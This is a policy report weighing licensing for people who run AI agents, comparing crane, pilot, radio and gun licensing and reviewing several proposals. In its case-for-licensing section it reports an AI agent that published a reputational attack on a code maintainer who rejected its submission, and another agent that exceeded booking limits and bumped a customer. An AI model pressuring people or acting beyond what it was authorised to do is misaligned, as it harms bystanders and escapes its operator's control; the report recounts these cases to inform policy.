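# Should running powerful AI agents require a license or qualification?

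## What it means to operate an AI agent, and what a license does

An operator license is a state's permission for a particular person to do something dangerous, such as driving a car, flying an aircraft or working a tower crane. It is separate from any approval of the machine, because a sound crane is still dangerous if its operator cannot judge a load. AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction, by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Millions of people now run them. The licensing question is whether people should have to show they are fit to run a powerful agent before doing so, as they must before driving or flying, or whether the law should instead regulate the companies that use agents or the agents themselves.

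### What an agent is

No agreed line separates agents from other AI. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a human. A chatbot that suggests tactics to a hacker ranks low on these measures, while a system that carries out the whole intrusion on one general instruction ranks high. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent more simply, as an AI system with tools that let it act. Neither approach sets the point at which an agent becomes "powerful", which a licensing law would have to do.

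A language model on its own only produces text. A layer of ordinary software, usually called scaffolding, turns it into an agent. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt, converts the reply into a command for a web browser or a code interpreter, and feeds the result back for the next step. This loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, gets stuck or is stopped by someone. In May 2024 agents still performed poorly. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop at which an agent, told to reserve a particular library book at a particular branch, reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. By February 2026 Anthropic was citing an estimate from the testing organization METR that one of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about half the time tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities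 are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and were getting harder to measure.

The scaffolding matters for licensing because someone other than the model's developer may supply it. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous once it has the passwords to a company's payment system, and it usually gets those passwords from someone who deploys or uses it, not from the developer.

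### What running one involves

Whoever runs an agent chooses a model, sets a goal, grants tools and permissions, monitors the work and stops it if necessary. The choice of model also affects who else can intervene. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can cut them off. The provider can't do this to users who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

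Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python and wants a script to reconcile the month's accounts. The accountant tells Claude Code, the company's coding agent, exactly which rules the script must enforce, then catches the odd case that it gets wrong. The study covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study leaves out agents that run unattended, which Anthropic counts as a substantial share of use.

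People supervise agents in different ways. Claude Code waits for approval before each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users switched approvals off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median in early 2026 was about 45 seconds, while one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes.) Practiced users seem to stop checking each step and instead step in when something looks wrong. Anyone designing a test for people who run agents would have to decide which of these habits to examine, knowing that approving every action looks more cautious but is more common among new users.

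The large case is OpenAI's use of agents in September 2026 to work on a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran them. Staff chose an unreleased model, gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, and let them run code and read a stored copy of the internet, under monitoring and in isolation. When a related problem was solved, staff moved agents over from other work and gave them the new result. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through, and used Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to combine the groups' best ideas. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished some 88 hours after the first launch. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem, an average of eight or nine a second. Nobody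 can read that fast, so supervision on this scale has to work through summaries, alarms and other software, and it has little in common with the accountant's.

Most use lies between the two. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than five million weekly users by June 2026, about a fifth of whom were knowledge workers rather than programmers. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of a small random sample of individual users had given an agent at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours, though a model estimated the times. Inside OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by that June, a total that adds up the hours of agents working in parallel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*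 reports that the company's research arm had 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. A license holder might therefore be responsible for one agent or for many running at once.

### Who the operator is

Here the operator is the person or organization that starts an agent, gives it goals and permissions, and can stop it. The accountant, who works alone, is an individual operator. An accounting firm that uses agents on its clients' books is a deployer, an organization that uses agents under its own authority. Anthropic, which trained the model, is the developer. One organization can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI did with the fluid-flow problem. When a firm's employee types the instruction, the firm is legally the operator but the employee is directing the agent, so a rule has to specify which of them it binds.

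Agents can also start other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much independence to build into agents, counts an agent that calls on a second agent as the second agent's "user". But in this report, an operator is always a person or an organization, however long the chain of agents.

The word "operator" means different things in different fields. In aviation, the operator is typically the airline, and the person at the controls is the pilot. Anthropic's rules for its models use "operator" for a business or individual that builds a product on Claude, and "user" for the person who talks to it. The European Union's AI Act uses the term more broadly, for providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* limits it to a user who makes most of the decisions while the agent helps. Under that definition, someone who launches an agent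 and checks on it occasionally would be an "observer". For licensing purposes, that person is an operator, and perhaps the one who most needs attention.

### Five kinds of permission

"License" is also an imprecise term. A car on a public road has usually been subject to several separate controls, and each may have a counterpart for agents.

| Kind | What it is | On the road | For agents |
|---|---|---|---|
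| License | Permission without which an activity is illegal, usually after a test or check, and open to withdrawal | Driving license | A permit to run agents above some level of power |
| Certification | A testing body's statement that a person has shown certain knowledge or skill | Advanced-driving certificate | An exam in supervising agents |
| Authorization | A regulator's permission for an organization to carry on an activity | A haulage company's permit to run trucks | Permission for a bank to let agents make payments |
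| Registration | Entry in a record, so that someone can identify a person, firm or agent | Number plate | A record that links an agent to its operator |
| Product approval | Permission to sell or use a machine or model, whoever runs it | Type approval of a car model | Permission to release an AI model |

Certification is voluntary unless a law or an employer requires it. Official names don't reliably distinguish the other kinds of permission. For example, the British permit for a haulage company is called a "goods vehicle operator's licence", but it is an authorization in the terms above because it goes to the business. Compulsory insurance is a related requirement rather than a permission. It mainly ensures that victims can be compensated, although an insurer that refuses to cover a high-risk driver can keep them off the road, just as an examiner can.

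Self-driving cars also show how responsibility can shift from the user to the developer. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European policy institute Interface, explains that under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in charge, is criminally liable for how a car drives itself. Interface proposes that liability for AI agents likewise shift from users to developers as users lose control. If that is right, a driving test matters less the better the car drives. But someone still decides where to send the car, and with an agent, that decision includes what it is allowed to access.

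### How a license could prevent harm

A licensing exam can require people to learn precautions they might otherwise learn from an accident, such as giving an agent a copy of the database instead of the live one, capping what it can spend, and checking that the stop button works before they need it. This helps only if there is a stable skill to teach, which is unclear when the models change every few months.

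A license can also use an exam or a background check to screen out people who are careless, incompetent or ill-intentioned. This would reduce harm even if the required course taught nothing, provided that the screening identifies the people who would have caused trouble.

A license can also help trace an agent to its operator. If an agent is flooding a hospital's network with requests, the hospital benefits from knowing who runs it and how to reach them. Licensing puts the operator's name on file, but simple registration does too, at much lower cost, so traceability alone justifies a register rather than a license. Under either system, the name helps only if something links it to the agent.

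Finally, a license can be taken away. That threat should weigh heavily on a consultant who runs agents for a living, but it matters little to someone who runs one twice a year and not at all to someone who never applied for a license.

### A yardstick

How much harm could all this prevent? A rough measure, and a simplification made here for the sake of comparison, is

**proportion of harm prevented = coverage × share × effect**

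Coverage is the fraction of agent activity that the license reaches. Share is the fraction of harm that comes from operators' ignorance, carelessness or malice, rather than from system faults that no operator could reasonably have prevented. Effect is the fraction of the harm from those failings that the license removes, through any of the four routes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a license covers 60% of AI agent activity, that operators' failings cause 30% of harm, and that the license prevents 20% of the harm those failings cause. Out of every 1,000 units of harm, 600 would arise in licensed activity. Operators' failings would cause 180 of those, and the license would prevent 36. The license would therefore prevent only 3.6% of all harm, because the three fractions multiply (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2).

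The first step of that calculation assumes that harm is spread evenly across activity, which is probably wrong. People who evade a license may be the ones it was meant to stop. If the unlicensed 40% of activity produces 80% of the harm from operators' failings, the license can reach only 60 of the 300 units of harm that operators cause. It then prevents 12 units, or 1.2% of all harm, a third of the first estimate. Uneven harm can also favor a license. If half of operator-caused harm comes from a dangerous 10% of activity, a license covering only that 10% would prevent 3% of all harm, nearly as much as the broad license with a sixth of the coverage.

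The other factors also affect each other. A harder exam may increase the effect among those who pass but lower coverage by pushing more people to run agents without a license. A small product doesn't rule out licensing, because the formula leaves out cost. Preventing 3.6% of a very large harm could justify a cheap test.

There are four competing positions on what the law should require. The first is to license every person who runs a powerful agent, much as states license drivers. The second is to have a regulator authorize each organization that deploys such agents, without licensing individuals. The third is to require firms to make a qualified, named person responsible for each agent. The fourth is to license no operators and rely on controls over the models and their developers, and on liability when harm occurs.

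## How operators are licensed for cranes, aircraft, amateur radio and firearms

Governments have licensed the operators of certain machines for more than a century, and a licensing law for AI agents would probably borrow from those systems. Crane certificates are mostly about skill. Pilot certificates also depend on health and recent practice. Amateur radio licenses keep users from jamming one another on shared airwaves, and gun licenses depend heavily on who the applicant is. The four systems also differ in which machines require a license, who does the testing, how beginners can practice legally, how holders lose their permission and who is exempt.

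### Cranes

In the United States, the main crane rules come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, and they bind the employer. OSHA's *Operator training, certification, and evaluation* requires a construction firm to train each crane operator, make sure the operator holds a certificate or license, and evaluate the operator itself before allowing unsupervised work. The requirement covers cranes that can lift more than 2,000 pounds, except for derricks and sideboom cranes. According to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*, OSHA does not require certificates for crane operators in general industry, such as factories.

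A crane operator can take tests run by a private organization that a national accrediting agency has approved, and the resulting certificate is valid with any employer. The employer can also run the tests itself, with an outside auditor checking them, but that certificate stops being valid when the operator changes jobs. Either kind lasts five years. Where a state or city has its own license and its program meets OSHA's minimum standards, the operator needs that license instead. *Worker Safety in the Construction Industry* (Levine, 2008) listed fifteen states that required certification before the federal government did, along with cities such as New York, Chicago and New Orleans. The usual crane certificate is thus a private body's judgment that the operator is competent, but it works as a license because the law requires certification.

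The written test covers the controls, the ground under the crane, power lines, and load charts, which operators use to work out how much the crane can lift in a given configuration. In the practical test, the operator inspects the crane, maneuvers a load, applies a load chart, and shuts the crane down safely.

Trainees may operate a crane before they are certified, but only if a trainer watches them continuously and does nothing that distracts from watching. Except with tower cranes, the trainer must also stay in direct line of sight. The trainer may leave for at most fifteen minutes in an hour, after setting specific tasks. Until they are certified, trainees may not work close to power lines, hoist people, lift over a shaft or take part in a lift that uses several cranes.

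In the United States, employers must evaluate crane operators even after an independent body has tested them. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018) explains how both requirements came about. For decades, OSHA had only told employers to use people "qualified by training or experience". Accidents continued, and a committee of employers, unions, manufacturers and insurers concluded that this duty was ineffective and that safety would not improve much without independent testing. OSHA accepted the argument in 2010, but it wrote the new rule so that the employer's duty to check competence would end when certification became compulsory. This surprised many in the industry, who called it a step backwards. OSHA postponed the certification deadline twice and then, in 2018, made both requirements permanent.

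Their main objection was that a certificate proves too little. Several employers compared it to a learner's permit. In the practical test, the operator raises and lowers a load and guides it around a course. The crane operators' union gave OSHA a long list of skills this leaves out, including judging wind, working from a barge, lifting loads the operator can't see, leveling the crane and hoisting in tight spaces. No test site can stage all of these conditions. OSHA also pointed to the 2008 collapse of a mobile crane at a Houston refinery, which killed four employees of the firm Deep South. The operator was certified for that type of crane, but its controls differed significantly from those the operator knew.

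Jim Wiethorn's 2014 analysis of 507 crane accidents for HAAG Engineering, on which OSHA relied, found strong evidence that training on the particular model matters. Wiethorn nevertheless argued against requiring a separate certificate for each model, because writing tests for the existing models would take decades, new models come out every year, and nobody could legally use a new crane until its test was ready. Under the rule OSHA adopted, the certificate covers what cranes of one type have in common, and the employer evaluates the operator on the rest. The employer must record the make, model and configuration used in the evaluation, and may then let the operator use other equipment that does not require substantially different skills.

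Much of OSHA's evidence for this arrangement comes from firms that already evaluated their operators, rather than from the firms more likely to cause concern. The duty is cheap because these firms were already doing evaluations. OSHA estimated that evaluations would cost $1.48 million a year for about 117,000 operators, or roughly $13 each. It also considered British Columbia's more centralized system, in which a public agency tracks operators' certificates and experience in an online database, but rejected it as impractical for the whole country.

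OSHA's 2010 rule originally required separate certificates for different lifting capacities as well as different types of crane. One employer complained that an operator who had passed the test for cranes up to 21 tons needed another exam to run a 23-ton crane. Another commenter estimated that about 83% of certificate holders would not have met the rule. Since hardly anyone could identify a safety benefit, OSHA dropped the capacity requirement in 2018, for a one-time saving that it estimated at nearly $26 million. More changes are coming. In *Paying Attention*, a column in a crane trade magazine, Clark (2026) predicted that they would mainly clarify the existing rules.

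California requires more than OSHA does. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operator Training, Certification, and Evaluation for Cranes and Derricks in Construction* adds a physical examination and a drug test to the written and practical exams, and keeps the employer's evaluation. The state also applies the four tests outside construction, where the California Code of Regulations' *Mobile Crane and Tower Crane* exempts mobile cranes with a boom shorter than 25 feet or a capacity below 15,000 pounds.

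California crane operators must pass the physical, drug and written tests again every five years. Those who have logged 1,000 hours on that type of crane since their last certificate can skip the practical exam, and 94% of operators seeking renewal say they qualify, according to Sumeshwar (2023) in *Petition File No. 598 Board Staff Evaluation*, a staff report to the state's safety board. Operators report their own hours on an honor system, though the certifying body is supposed to verify them. An advisory committee set the 1,000-hour threshold based on its members' experience and consensus. In 2023 the National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators (NCCCO), a nonprofit testing body, asked the state to let certifiers set their own thresholds. It argued that a city utility worker who needs a crane only occasionally could hardly reach 1,000 hours on each type. Sumeshwar recommended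 refusing the request and credited the existing rule with a fall in crane incidents, but gave no numbers. In January 2024 the board agreed only to have a committee consider the matter, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Crane Operator Recertification Requirements Petition 598 AC minutes*.

Crane operators rarely lose their certification. NCCCO's *Certificant Misconduct Leads to Disciplinary Action* (2014) reports that the organization investigated just over 40 allegations in 2013, took action in six cases, found eight unfounded and still had others open at the end of the year. Its percentages imply more than 80,000 certified operators, so it disciplined fewer than one in 10,000. The usual offenses were cheating in exams, forging cards, dangerous operation and failed drug tests. Penalties range up to a lifetime ban, and operators can appeal. Most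 complaints came from employers, so the system depends on someone at the site noticing misconduct and reporting it.

A ban from one private certifier may not end an operator's career. The Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *Compliance and Disciplinary Processes* compares the five certifiers whose certificates the state accepts. Two publish formal disciplinary procedures with committees, and the other three are much less explicit. Losing a certificate closes one route to legal work, but the department says the practical effect depends on state law and on how employers check.

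### Aircraft and small drones

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilot certificates at several levels. Each higher level allows more kinds of flying but requires more training and, in most cases, stricter medical checks. The main levels for airplanes are listed below.

| Permission | Usual minimum flight time | Medical requirement | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
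| None (ultralight) | None | None | Flying alone, for recreation, in a very light and slow craft |
| Sport pilot | 20 hours | A driver's license, for daytime flying | Smaller airplanes, with one passenger |
| Private pilot | 40 hours | Medical certificate or a simplified alternative | Carrying passengers, but not for pay |
| Commercial pilot | 250 hours | Stricter medical certificate | Paid flying |
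| Airline transport pilot | 1,500 hours | Strictest medical certificate | Captaining an airliner |

The private certificate is the standard one for amateur pilots. *Aeronautical experience*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires at least 20 of the 40 hours to be with an instructor and 10 alone, and leaves the rest to the student. The training must include night landings, flying by instruments and a solo trip of 150 nautical miles. For the sport certificate, the eCFR's *What aeronautical experience must I have to apply for a sport pilot* sets the minimum at 15 hours with an instructor and 5 alone. Candidates for either certificate take a written test and then a flight test, usually with a private examiner appointed by the FAA. Students fly alone well before the flight test, once an instructor has signed their logbook. A crane trainee's trainer watches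 on site, but a flight instructor may be a hundred miles away during a solo flight and so has to judge beforehand that the student is ready.

A certificate does not cover every aircraft. eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires a separate rating for each type of jet or large airplane. AOPA's *So You Want to Get Typed?*, from a pilots' association, explains that "large" means more than 12,500 pounds and that pilots earn the rating in a practical test and keep it permanently. For smaller steps up, such as to an airplane with more than 200 horsepower or one with a tailwheel, which is harder to land, a pilot needs only an instructor's signature. The FAA reserves its own tests for the biggest differences between aircraft and leaves smaller ones to instructors, much as OSHA leaves smaller differences between cranes to employers.

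Since 2025 the FAA has had a category for aircraft with "simplified flight controls", which loosens some licensing rules and tightens others. According to FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, a briefing on the new rules, sport pilots may now fly helicopters, but only ones with simplified controls. Every pilot of an aircraft in this category needs training and an instructor's signature for that particular make and model. Someone who takes the flight test in one gets a certificate for that model alone, and has to pass again with conventional controls to remove the restriction. Hours in these aircraft mostly don't count toward a higher certificate. The reason is presumably that makers choose how an automated aircraft behaves, so two models can differ more than two conventional airplanes would. No aircraft yet had the designation when the FAA gave the briefing,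 so nobody knew how well the arrangement would work.

Pilot certificates don't expire, but to keep using one, a pilot needs a review flight with an instructor every two years. Carrying passengers also requires three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Medical certificates do expire. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate, and the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency.

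At the lowest tier of aircraft licensing, the FAA limits the aircraft but doesn't require the pilot to qualify. Under the eCFR's rules for ultralights, a powered one must have a single seat, weigh less than 254 pounds, carry no more than five gallons of fuel and fly no faster than 55 knots. The pilot can be any age and needs no training, test or medical examination, and the aircraft needs no registration. Other rules keep ultralights away from towns and crowds, and the pilot is the person most likely to die in an accident.

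Small drones carry no passengers, but they can fall on people or hit an airliner. Anyone who flies one weighing under 55 pounds for work needs a remote pilot certificate. Applicants must be at least 16, pass a 60-question written exam at a testing center and clear a federal security check. They don't need a flight test or a medical exam. Certificate holders must complete a free online refresher course every two years. Someone without a certificate may fly under the direct supervision of a certified pilot who can take over the controls immediately.

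Hobbyist drone pilots face lighter requirements. They take a short, free online safety test, which nobody fails because they can correct wrong answers until all are right. The test is meant to make people read the rules. The FAA relies more on identification. Most drones above 250 grams must be registered and must broadcast their identity and position, so the authorities can match a drone to its owner.

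Under the US rules for flying drones for work, a pilot needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly more than one at a time. Companies that stage light shows with hundreds of drones get waivers by convincing the FAA that their software and procedures make the show safe. Planned US rules for long-distance drone flights would go further and make the organization operating the drones mainly responsible.

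### Amateur radio

Anyone may listen to the amateur bands, but transmitting on them requires a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The danger is mostly interference. A badly built or badly run transmitter can drown out other people's signals over a wide area, including those of emergency services if it strays onto their frequencies.

The FCC issues three grades of amateur radio license. The entry-level Technician license covers mainly local communication, the General license opens most of the short-wave bands on which signals travel around the world, and the Amateur Extra license opens the rest. A candidate must answer 26 of 35 questions correctly for each of the two lower grades and 37 of 50 for the top one. There is no practical test, supervised practice, medical check or minimum age. Since the 1980s, the FCC has left the exams to teams of three volunteers, who must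 hold a suitable license. Other volunteers write the questions and publish the whole pool with the answers, so a candidate with a good memory can pass without understanding much. Unlicensed people can speak over the air if a licensed operator controls the station.

Each amateur radio license comes with a call sign, which the operator must transmit at least every ten minutes and at the end of every contact. A listener who hears interference can look up the call sign in a public database and find the license holder's name. Offenders can leave out their call sign or use somebody else's, but other amateurs with directional antennas are often good at tracing a signal to its source.

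An amateur radio license lets its holder build a transmitter from parts, or modify a commercial one, and put it on the air without asking for approval. The holder is then responsible for keeping the signal clean. In effect, the FCC tests the operator because it no longer tests the equipment. For mobile phones, Wi-Fi routers and citizens band radios, the FCC approves the design of the transmitter before it is sold, and the user needs no license.

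For most of the twentieth century, amateurs also had to pass a test in Morse code. This made sense at first because they shared the airwaves with ships and coastal stations that communicated in Morse, and had to understand an order to stop transmitting. An international treaty later made the test compulsory for anyone using the short-wave bands. Voice and then digital signals took over, and by 1999 the world's shipping had replaced Morse in its distress system, but the exam remained. The FCC created a license without a Morse test in 1991, cut the required speed to five words a minute in 2000, and abolished the test in 2007, four years after countries agreed to make it optional. By then its remaining defenders tended to value it as proof of commitment rather than for its original purpose, and people who have already passed an exam have little reason to want it abolished.

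An amateur license lasts ten years, and the holder renews it without another test. The FCC can fine operators and revoke licenses.

### Firearms

Pilot and crane licensing tend to involve checking both who the applicant is and whether they can handle the machine. For guns, some places check only one of these. Some places also require permission to own a gun, while others require it only to acquire one, a system Americans call permit-to-purchase.

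Great Britain screens its rifle owners closely but does not generally test them. Before issuing a certificate, the police check criminal records, ask the applicant's doctor about relevant illnesses, contact referees and inspect where the gun will be kept. The applicant must also show a good reason for each rifle, such as membership of a target club or permission to shoot deer on someone's land. The certificate lists each gun and lasts five years, but the police can revoke it sooner if the holder becomes a danger. Newcomers can shoot at an approved club without a certificate, and most low-powered air rifles are exempt in England and Wales.

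In Maryland, most people need a Handgun Qualification License before they can buy a handgun. The state police take fingerprints, run a background check, and require a safety course in which the applicant fires at least one live round. The course takes four hours, far less than the 40 hours required of a private pilot. The license lasts ten years. Police officers and members of the armed forces are exempt, and so are people who already owned a handgun when the law took effect in 2013, as long as they don't acquire another.

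Canada requires a license to possess any ordinary firearm. Applicants first take a safety course and must score at least 80% on both a written test and a practical test in which they handle unloaded guns in front of an instructor. Handguns and other restricted weapons require a second course. Officials separately look into applicants' criminal history, mental health and any history of violence, contact their references, and notify current and recent partners, who can raise concerns. First-time applicants wait at least 28 days. An unlicensed person may use a gun under the direct supervision of someone who holds the right license.

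The Canadian firearms license lasts five years, and during that time a computer system checks license holders against new police reports every day. A match can prompt a review and the loss of the license. Crane certifiers, by contrast, mostly wait for a complaint. Daily screening is possible because police already record the behavior that worries them. It does nothing about people who never apply for a license, and someone who makes a gun at home can avoid the dealer who would have asked to see one.

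### How AI agents compare

The table sets the four precedents beside AI agents on the features that seem to make licensing easier or harder.

| | Cranes | Aircraft | Amateur radio | Firearms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count the machines? | Yes: large, costly and in plain view | Yes, by registration number, except ultralights | No: people build their own | Partly: Canada registers handguns but not most hunting rifles | On hosted models, by the provider; on downloaded models, no |
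| Can others identify the operator during use? | Yes: in the cab, on the employer's records | Usually, through the aircraft's markings or signal | Yes, if the operator gives the call sign | Rarely; a serial number may help afterwards | The provider may know the account holder; outsiders usually can't tell |
| Does one person run one machine? | Yes | Yes, or two pilots share one; drone shows need a waiver | Usually, though some stations run automatically | Yes | Often not: one person can run many at once |
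| How fast do the machines change? | New models every year, same principles | Slowly; designs stay in service for decades | Slowly | Very slowly | Within months |
| Who suffers from an error? | Mostly other workers | Pilot, passengers, sometimes people below | Other users of the airwaves | The owner, the household or strangers | Clients, employers or strangers anywhere |

The last row matters because people whose own lives are at risk have a reason to learn even if no law requires it. In Wiethorn's accident sample, which overrepresents large accidents, 28 of the 141 employees who died were crane operators, so OSHA calculated that about four other workers died for each operator. Someone who runs an AI agent faces no physical danger from it, and in that respect is more like a drone pilot than an airline captain.

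The speed of change is harder to accommodate. A five-year certificate earned in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, would still be valid at the end of 2026. Renewing more often would help only if examiners could rewrite the test as quickly as agents change. The alternative is to test lasting principles and have someone who knows the particular machine check the rest, as the crane and aircraft rules do. For agents, the principles might include limiting permissions and keeping backups.

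That arrangement relies on someone who knows both the operator and the machine. On a building site this is the employer, and at an airfield it is the instructor who signs the logbook. A bank that uses AI agents could appoint someone to evaluate its staff on each new model. An accountant who works alone has no employer to do this, and there are no licensed instructors for AI agents. Amateur radio licensing does not require such a person, but its exam tests only what a candidate can learn from a published list of questions.

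## The case for licensing every person who runs a powerful agent

The case for licensing individuals, such as the accountant who works alone, rests on harm to strangers. The law usually lets people risk their own property, including files that an agent might wreck, but an agent with an email account and a web browser can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the agent then wrote and published an article attacking Shambaugh's reputation, in an apparent attempt to force the code through. A less serious case followed in Australia in August, when someone asked an agent to book gym classes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*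 (2026) reports that the agent booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it.

The operator is often the last person able to stop an agent like these. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, according to a later post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Shambaugh could see the article but didn't know whom to contact. Only the operator could see all of the agent's activity and switch it off, but left it running for another six days. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator, still anonymous, calls the project a "social experiment". The operator also apologized, and denied having ordered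 the article or read it before it appeared.

If a license had been required, Shambaugh might not have had to rely on the operator's conscience. A licensing course could have taught the operator to read anything the agent wrote about a named person before it went out. If the agent had carried a license number, Shambaugh could have reported the number the same day, and a regulator could have suspended the license and cut the agent off from every provider that checked licenses. However, an operator who wanted to stay anonymous might never have applied.

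### The AI Driver's Licence

The fullest proposal for licensing users is *The AI Driver's Licence*, which joshua w and others posted on the forum LessWrong when OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was among the most capable models. They argue that existing rules mostly bind developers and the companies that offer AI, and do little about users who set out to misuse it. Under their plan, anyone using an "advanced" AI system would need a license, whether or not it was an agent. For now, they define "advanced" as any system in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act.

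An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would write the requirements, and governments would put them into law, as several have done with ISO's standard for medical devices. The proposal calls for a single body because governments working separately would duplicate the work and end up with different rules.

Independent organizations would run the courses and issue the licenses. The writers concede that government offices would secure better compliance, but expect them to be slower and more expensive. They predict that the cheapest and most convenient licenses will win the most customers, and they see this as an advantage. It is also a danger, because issuers can most easily make an exam convenient by making it easy. Government audits of the issuers, which are part of the plan, would help, and so would a common pool of questions like the one for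 amateur radio.

Study and exam would both be online and together take five to twelve hours, a rough estimate because nobody has written the syllabus. The proposal calls for a low price so that income doesn't decide who can use advanced AI. It also suggests that governments pay at first, which would give people less reason to dodge the requirement. The proposed training is modeled on a free online course in research ethics that takes about five hours. PhysioNet, a medical database at MIT, releases patient data only to researchers who have passed that course.

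AI companies would similarly have to check that each customer holds a license, and companies and customers would both face penalties for breaking the rules. According to the proposal, this check would add little work in China, where the law already makes companies verify users' real names.

The proposal would not require a background check. It accepts that checks on gun buyers work, citing a 15% drop in homicides, but argues that checks on AI users would cost too much, delay the scheme and make it unpopular. This is a weakness because malicious use is one of the two risks the proposal most aims to reduce (the other is accidents inside organizations), and a malicious person can pass an ethics exam. The license's only safeguards against such people would be a name on file and the threat of losing access.

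One class of license would cover every advanced system. The writers argue that types of AI model change too quickly for separate classes, like those for cars and trucks, and that a single class is simpler to introduce. They also cite research by Siegel and colleagues, who found that laws about who may own a gun work better than laws about which guns people may own. But laws about who may own a gun rely largely on background checks, which the proposed license doesn't require, so the finding is weak support for it.

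The proposal acknowledges several limits. A license does not make the model itself safe, so the model may misbehave even for a careful, licensed user. Licensing would also not address the risk that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. Users might turn to foreign services, burdensome rules might create a black market, and the largest companies might gain even more power. The proposal presents the license as one layer of protection among several and calls for a much deeper feasibility study.

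### Licensing only agents that spend money

In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the futurist Sinead Bovell would license far fewer people. She would require a license for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets, but not for those that fill in forms or help fix code.

Bovell models agent licensing on the credit card. A licensing company, which Bovell calls "BISA" after Visa, would verify that the applicant is a real person and license that person's agent. The owner would be responsible for whatever the agent did, as a cardholder is for purchases. An airline would have to check that an agent's license was valid before selling it a ticket. BISA would revoke the license of anyone who used an agent for fraud, and would shut down hacked agents. A business would hold a corporate license for its high-value transactions instead of a separate license for each agent.

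Bovell doesn't mention an exam, so this license would be closer to a revocable registration. It would identify operators and allow them to be removed, but wouldn't train them. Its advantage is that sellers do the checking and can refuse an unlicensed agent whichever model it runs on. Its weakness is that agents can do plenty of harm without paying for anything, as the agent that attacked Shambaugh did. Bovell also suggests considering licenses or tracking for agents that shape online discussion, but doesn't say how they would work.

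According to Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents 'Personal Identification Codes'*, Estonia plans to give each agent a code that officials can trace to the person or company behind it. This would cover the identification half of licensing.

### A license as a reward

RealistSec's *The Autonomous License Compact*, a proposal published on GitHub in 2026, includes an exam and an identity check. It borrows from Britain's rules on risky crypto investments, under which customers must pass a test before they can buy. Anyone who failed the AI exam twice would have to wait 24 hours, and after six failures would need formal training. Learners could build agents and test them in a closed environment, but only a license holder could deploy one. Companies would need a separate permit.

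The AI provider would enforce the license automatically. An agent would receive a 15-minute pass, which the provider would renew only while the operator's license was valid. If every provider that Shambaugh's attacker used had done this, suspending the license would have stopped the agent within 15 minutes. RealistSec admits that a simple program the agent had already started might keep running, though the agent could no longer correct or redirect it.

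RealistSec wants people to see the license as an upgrade. Holders would get models with fewer safety restrictions, and providers that checked licenses would no longer be liable for what those customers' agents did. That would make the scheme more attractive to both groups, but it could also increase harm if the exam taught little, because the law would have loosened the safeguards on the models and weakened the providers' reasons to maintain them.

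Individual licensing has few other published defenders. The three proposals above are a forum post, a newsletter and a GitHub page. Several writers use the phrase "driver's license" for something milder. Psychology Today's *Do We Need a Driver's License to Use AI?* calls for AI users in general to learn critical thinking and how algorithms work, and AI Waypoints' *High schoolers now need an AI driver's license too* describes a teaching framework. Academic proposals tend to focus on approving the agent rather than the person who runs it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, for example, would have outside bodies issue certificates to developers, stating how independently an agent can behave. In the United States, a draft bill, summarized by Senator Warner's office in *AI AGENT Act* (2026), would give individuals a right to appoint agents to shop, bank and book travel for them. A licensing law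 would require people to pass an exam before they could use that right.

### What an exam would test

Suppose the owner of a small furniture-rental firm runs fifty agents that have access to the firm's email, bank account and customer database. What should the owner have to know?

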